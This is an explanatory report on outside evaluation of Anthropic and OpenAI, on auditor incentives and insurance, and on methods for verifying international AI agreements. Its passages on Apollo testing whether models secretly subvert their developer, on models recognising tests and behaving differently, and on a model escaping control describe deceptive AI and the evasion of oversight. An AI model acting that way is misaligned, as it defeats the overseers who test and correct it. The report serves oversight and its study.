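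They also admitted that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting. An evaluator that wants to investigate the next incident needs the company's permission, so it has a reason to be tactful about this one, even if the company isn't paying it.

Six days was also far less time than METR thinks a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. It expects this to take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

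### Promises in September and bargaining in October

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI companies to have embedded evaluators who can publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow Anthropic and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have editorial independence.

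President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The voluntary one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but does not specify who the evaluators should be or what they should see. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

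Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

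Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it redacted only confidential information. The Reuters account relies on unnamed sources, but Anthropic conceded part of it in its reply.

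Concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because a description of how a company trained a model may help a competitor copy it. But the same description may be the only way to explain why the model is dangerous, so any rule that protects all commercially valuable information will also hide some evidence about risk.

### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Except on a few subjects, Anthropic's staff can speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

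Reuters reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but their partnership is at an early stage.

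OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

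| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Models, data, records and staff chosen for each project; no internal Slack messages |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
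| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; OpenAI has paid some earlier outside testers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Selection | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses |

The two agreements are more alike on redaction than on their other terms, and under both, readers will at least know that something is missing. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

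### What a narrow assignment leaves out

OpenAI's evaluators each have a defined question, which might produce a more specific report than a general invitation to look around. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers will be able to see which claims Apollo accepted and which it could not assess.

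But the choice of question also limits what evaluators examine. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator on one of these projects would have had no reason to look into the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether OpenAI had applied safeguards its framework required.

OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the one METR proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had asked to study internal incidents. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The two have provisionally agreed to a second, broader project on monitoring but have not settled its scope.

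Restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than limits on documents. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outside researchers need to interview employees, who can point out the researchers' blind spots. In the same report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

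Even an approved conversation may not lead to a published finding. Apollo can use what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a colleague switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but when no documents exist, it lets the company control whether Apollo can use the testimony. A request for confirmation may also reveal who talked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

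Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Resident bank examiners have similar access, but they work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose them. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and its only power is to publish what it finds.

METR had already shown that it would publish criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any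 other evaluator. This one case doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release, but it counts against the suspicion that the company rewards only flattering reviewers.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Between the September pledges and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

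Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

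OpenAI says it investigated the three safety researchers it fired and found that all of them had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the company's statement, which denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The statement also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter, without saying what it was. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

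Outsiders can't tell which account is right while OpenAI withholds the details, though employers often have good reasons not to publish such details. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without clearance may break a company rule and still help the evaluator do its job. Because the company decides what needs clearance, it can also decide how much its employees may help evaluators.

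Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. California's SB 53 would not necessarily protect employees who do, because it does not list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR tries to avoid depending on AI companies for money. It does not accept payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, although companies give it access to and free use of their models. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

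These rules deal with the incentive that corrupted audits in Gujarat, where factories paid their auditors. They don't remove METR's need for access, and they could introduce a different bias. Donors who worry about AI may prefer evaluators who find danger, much as some investors preferred generous grades from a credit rating agency. But METR's published work is not always alarming. One of its best-known studies found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

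Commercial evaluators have other ties to AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to a client still has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

### Four levels of assurance

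Outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly evaluations and reviews rather than audits against a stated standard. In January 2026, a group of researchers described what frontier AI auditing would require. The public cannot check many safety claims because the evidence is legitimately confidential, so the researchers proposed giving an independent auditor secure access to that evidence and publishing the auditor's conclusion.

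The four proposed AI Assurance Levels are meant to help readers tell a quick check from a thorough one. An audit at the first level examines particular systems for a limited time and still relies heavily on what the company says. Audits at higher levels cover the company as a whole, give the auditor more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

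A label of this kind could distinguish a company that gave an outside team a week with a finished model from one that let auditors examine training records for months. Both might announce that outsiders had checked their safety claims. METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably goes beyond the first level, but METR sees much of the evidence through systems that Anthropic runs. A company determined to hide something could keep it out of those systems, so the arrangement would not meet the fourth level.

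To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would also have them disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine. Standard contracts would stop a company from narrowing an audit's scope to avoid scrutiny, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it had audited. The researchers also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the client. Such rules would have changed OpenAI's November agreements, because the company negotiated a separate scope with each evaluator.

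### Licensed auditors

Governments could also decide who may audit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a regulatory market, in which the government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete for business by finding cheaper or better methods. The government would supervise them and could take away their licences.

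This would let specialists adapt the detailed rules faster than a legislature could. It also puts a public body in charge of the goal, which California's SB 53 leaves to the developer. But the government has to know whether a private regulator is achieving that goal. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that might happen once in decades, a lax regulator could have the same record as a strict one for years. The government would need to inspect some companies itself to find out which regulators are lax.

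As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It would also make lenient certification more valuable, because even an undeserved certificate would help protect a developer from lawsuits by people it harmed. AB 1405, a more modest bill introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

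The federal draft bill of June 2026 also relies on licensed auditors. Licensing lets the government exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but under the draft the developer would still hire the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would stop other states from copying Illinois's audit requirement.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A company that can choose among licensed auditors may look for the most lenient one. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a company with serious failings, and their mistakes are independent. Such a company passes 20 percent of the time if it is assigned one auditor at random, but 67 percent of the time if it can hire all five for a preliminary opinion and publish only the best (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). This happens even if every auditor is honest. If auditors also know they could lose clients by being strict, the result will be worse.

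Random assignment and re-checks reduced this problem in Gujarat, but they require a supply of interchangeable auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in saying so, because a shortage is an argument against compulsory audits, but the shortage is real. The Hugging Face investigation and the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI all involved METR, and many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one.

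Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. A two-year waiting period would exclude people whose knowledge of training methods might be out of date by the time it ended. One compromise would be to let former employees audit any company except their former employer, although they might still hope to return to the industry.

Companies could also increase the supply of evaluators by offering longer contracts and reliable access, so that more organisations could afford to hire and train specialists. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". With more evaluators available, each company would depend less on METR, but it could also replace any evaluator more easily, which would weaken that evaluator's position in a dispute over publication.

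Better auditors also cannot make up for a weak standard, such as a safety framework that promises very few tests. METR could criticise the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report because its review covered more than procedures. The federal draft ties the audit to the company's own plan, so a licensed auditor would have less room for such criticism unless the licence also required an opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

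### Making insurers pay for mistakes

An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation but does not usually pay for the harm, whereas an insurer does. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has therefore argued for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount of cover depending on how much harm a model could do. The insurer would examine the developer before setting a price, and could offer a lower premium in return for more tests or safeguards. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer could not release it.

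An insurer that evaluates a model and covers the harm it causes has a direct interest in judging the risk correctly. A lenient insurer attracts clients, as a lenient auditor does, but it loses money when their models cause damage. A developer's premium would also rise with its risk before anything went wrong, so safety work could pay for itself through lower premiums. The scheme works only if the law makes developers liable for the harm, because an insurer has nothing to cover if victims cannot sue successfully.

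Insurance works least well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage in a year. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000, a thousandth of the expected damage, so the premium would give the developer almost no reason to reduce the risk. A larger policy would help only up to the amount insurers could pay, and a catastrophe on that scale might bankrupt them along with the developer.

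Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages when a model causes smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $1 million of damage, the court could add a sum for the much greater harm it might have caused. This would give the developer a reason to prevent the conduct that leads to disasters, and its insurer too if the policy covered such awards. But some catastrophes may happen without a smaller incident first, and a court would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen.

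Insurers price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but no one has comparable records for frontier models, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Until they had such records, insurers would have to rely on evaluations, many of which the developer designs and runs. Lawmakers may also respond to gaps in cover by limiting liability, as they did for US nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has required reactor operators to carry insurance but has capped their liability, because private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident.

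## Proposals to verify AI agreements without relying on developers' reports

Auditors and insurers both depend on tests that AI developers design or permit. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence about developers in the other countries that neither those developers nor their governments could alter. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states might verify one. Most of their proposals start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

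### Which facts leave physical evidence

A company can easily copy or hide a model, its training data and its code, because they are all files. Chips are harder to hide because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip and track it to a data centre.

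A large data centre uses a lot of electricity, needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and employs people who may disclose what it does. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) sort methods of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellite imaging needs almost none, inspections need permission to enter, and some methods need rules about the chips.

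None of this physical evidence shows what the chips are computing. A company needs the same hardware to train a model for medical research as for cyberattacks. To tell the two apart, inspectors need the developer's own records and a way to test whether they are genuine.

### Checking training records by sampling

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for verifying AI agreements without relying on developers' reports. Software built into each chip would take snapshots, at random moments, of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It would store a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would keep the snapshots and a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track who owned each chip.

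Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the codes stored on them and ask for the training transcript for each code. They could then rerun short segments of the training to check whether they produce the recorded result. A developer might be able to construct a false transcript that passes, and researchers are still looking for tests that would catch one.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections low. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year. In any month, about 95 percent of the chips involved would save at least one snapshot, so checking one random chip would have a 3.8 percent chance of finding evidence. Sixty checks over the year would have about a 90 percent chance. The method reliably catches only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

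Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect training runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Many older chips also lack the security features that the scheme requires.

### Four ways to cheat and six layers of checks

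*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, begins with the ways a developer could cheat. It could falsify its records, openly declare prohibited work and hope nobody noticed, run undeclared work in a known data centre, or use a hidden one. A developer that wants to cheat will pick the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch false records 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time, the developer would use the hidden data centre and have a 20 percent chance of being caught.

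The working paper describes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four methods of cheating. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could sign certificates of what each chip computed.
- Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and reveal whether the chips did more work than the developer declared.

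Security features built into chips give the most detailed evidence, but the developer holds the chips and can tamper with them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of these features. If the features proved unsafe, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices that both sides could inspect in advance, and some versions would work with existing chips.

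The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Inspectors could regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to stop them from reporting. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would depend on many people's silence. But proof of illegal Soviet whaling became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though many people had known about it. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, loyal team might keep a secret, and that AI systems could reduce the number of people a project needs.

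### How small a hidden cluster could be

The time that a training run takes follows from simple arithmetic:

time = operations / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of this speed, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It then completes a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, in about 29 days.

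Someone who could wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 7,900 would draw about 7.9 MW.

| Size of run, in operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 7.9 MW |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 79 MW |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

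Satellites work well only for the largest of these clusters. In one study, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look odd beside such a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A hidden cluster for a run of 10^26 could therefore be slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the study was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that developers who tried might conceal even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

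Inspectors who count chips do not need to recognise the buildings that house them. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for more than 120 clusters of 7,900 chips each. To rule out even one such cluster, inspectors would need to account for more than 99.96 percent of all chips.

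A developer could also hide the run in a data centre it has declared. A centre with 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year using about 8 percent of its capacity, so power sensors with an error larger than 8 percent could miss the run. Baker and colleagues consider such sensors best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Smaller runs as methods improve

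Better training methods make any fixed limit less useful, because developers need less computing to produce an equally capable model. If the computing required fell by two-thirds a year, the hidden cluster of 7,900 chips would need only about 2,600 after one year and 880 after two. Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does, because inspectors can follow chips from the factory no matter how few a training run needs.

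Developers may also learn to spread a run over many small data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that this will work almost as well as using one large site. If so, verification would have to cover small data centres too.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand the dangers and prepare defences. An agreement might still be worthwhile, but governments would have to use the time it gave them.

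### What a record of computing cannot show

Verified records could establish how much computing a developer did, where, and perhaps with what data, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. This is because a training run below the limit might produce a model that could help someone build a weapon, while a larger run might produce a harmless weather-forecasting model. The owner of a dangerous model can also copy it without leaving a trace.

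Nuclear inspectors can identify some banned weapons with instruments, but no comparable instrument can measure whether an AI model will cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

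Some of the same technology could make evaluations more trustworthy. A secure chip could certify that a given test, run on a given model, produced a given score, so a developer could not invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. But the certificate would not show that the test was relevant or that the testers had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

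A developer will not want inspectors to copy its model, which may be worth billions of dollars, and inspectors will not want to reveal their test questions. They could run the tests on a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspectors would supply the machines and make sure they ran correctly, while the developer controlled what left the room. If only a "pass" or "fail" could leave, neither side would learn much about the other's secrets.

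The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Such evaluations would be much harder between rival governments, because each side would worry about hidden flaws in the other's equipment.

A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets, a worry Iran has about nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Both countries could retaliate, but smaller countries with data centres might not be able to.

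### Models that recognise a test

A dishonest company might recognise an inspector from the questions or the internet address and supply answers from a safer model. Certificates could prevent this by confirming which model answered. They cannot solve the problem Apollo Research raised, in which the model recognises the test and behaves differently, perhaps without its developer's knowledge. A guarded room might make this problem worse, because the lack of an internet connection and the unusual number of questions about dangerous subjects could reveal the test to the model.

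Records of ordinary use offer a partial solution, because a model cannot change its behaviour in past conversations. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare data on how people use their models, and inspectors could examine a sample confidentially. But if a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, an inspector who reads 100,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The records also don't exist before a model's release, when the decision matters most, and they reveal little about abilities that nobody has tried to use.

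Shavit also lists a possible test in which inspectors train the model further on a dangerous task and measure how well it then performs. This may uncover a concealed ability, but it does not show how the model would tend to behave.

### What is ready and what is not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Many of the technical methods are much less advanced.

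| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Available now | Satellite images of large sites, on-site and video inspections, staff interviews, whistleblower programmes |
| Partly built or on trial | Security features in AI chips, certificates of how a model was trained, confidential evaluations, rerunning samples of training |
| Proposed | Taps on all traffic between chips, sensors that account for a whole cluster's work, tamper-proof chips that refuse prohibited tasks, a worldwide chip register |

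Even the available methods have little track record with AI, because no AI treaty has used them. New proposals also tend to solve only part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a known cluster, but explicitly excludes hidden clusters.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Nobody has tested this technology against a determined government, so the estimate may be optimistic.

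### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

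Neither the US nor China appears to have publicly proposed a way to verify what the other does. Exchanging advice on tests requires little verification, but the incident channel would depend on self-reporting at two stages. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to disclose to each other. A company could hide an incident from its government, or the government could decide not to pass it on.

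After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. A promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they examined, even after five years of work, because armed forces will not let a rival inspect their weapons' software.

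A broader agreement seems unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move China opposed.

Export controls may be the first large test of chip verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that the United States could enforce its export rules now by checking chips' locations and users, and that the experience would help with later international agreements. The technology might carry over, but China would have little reason to trust equipment the United States designed to police Chinese purchases. For a treaty, both countries would need to examine the devices and agree on how they work.
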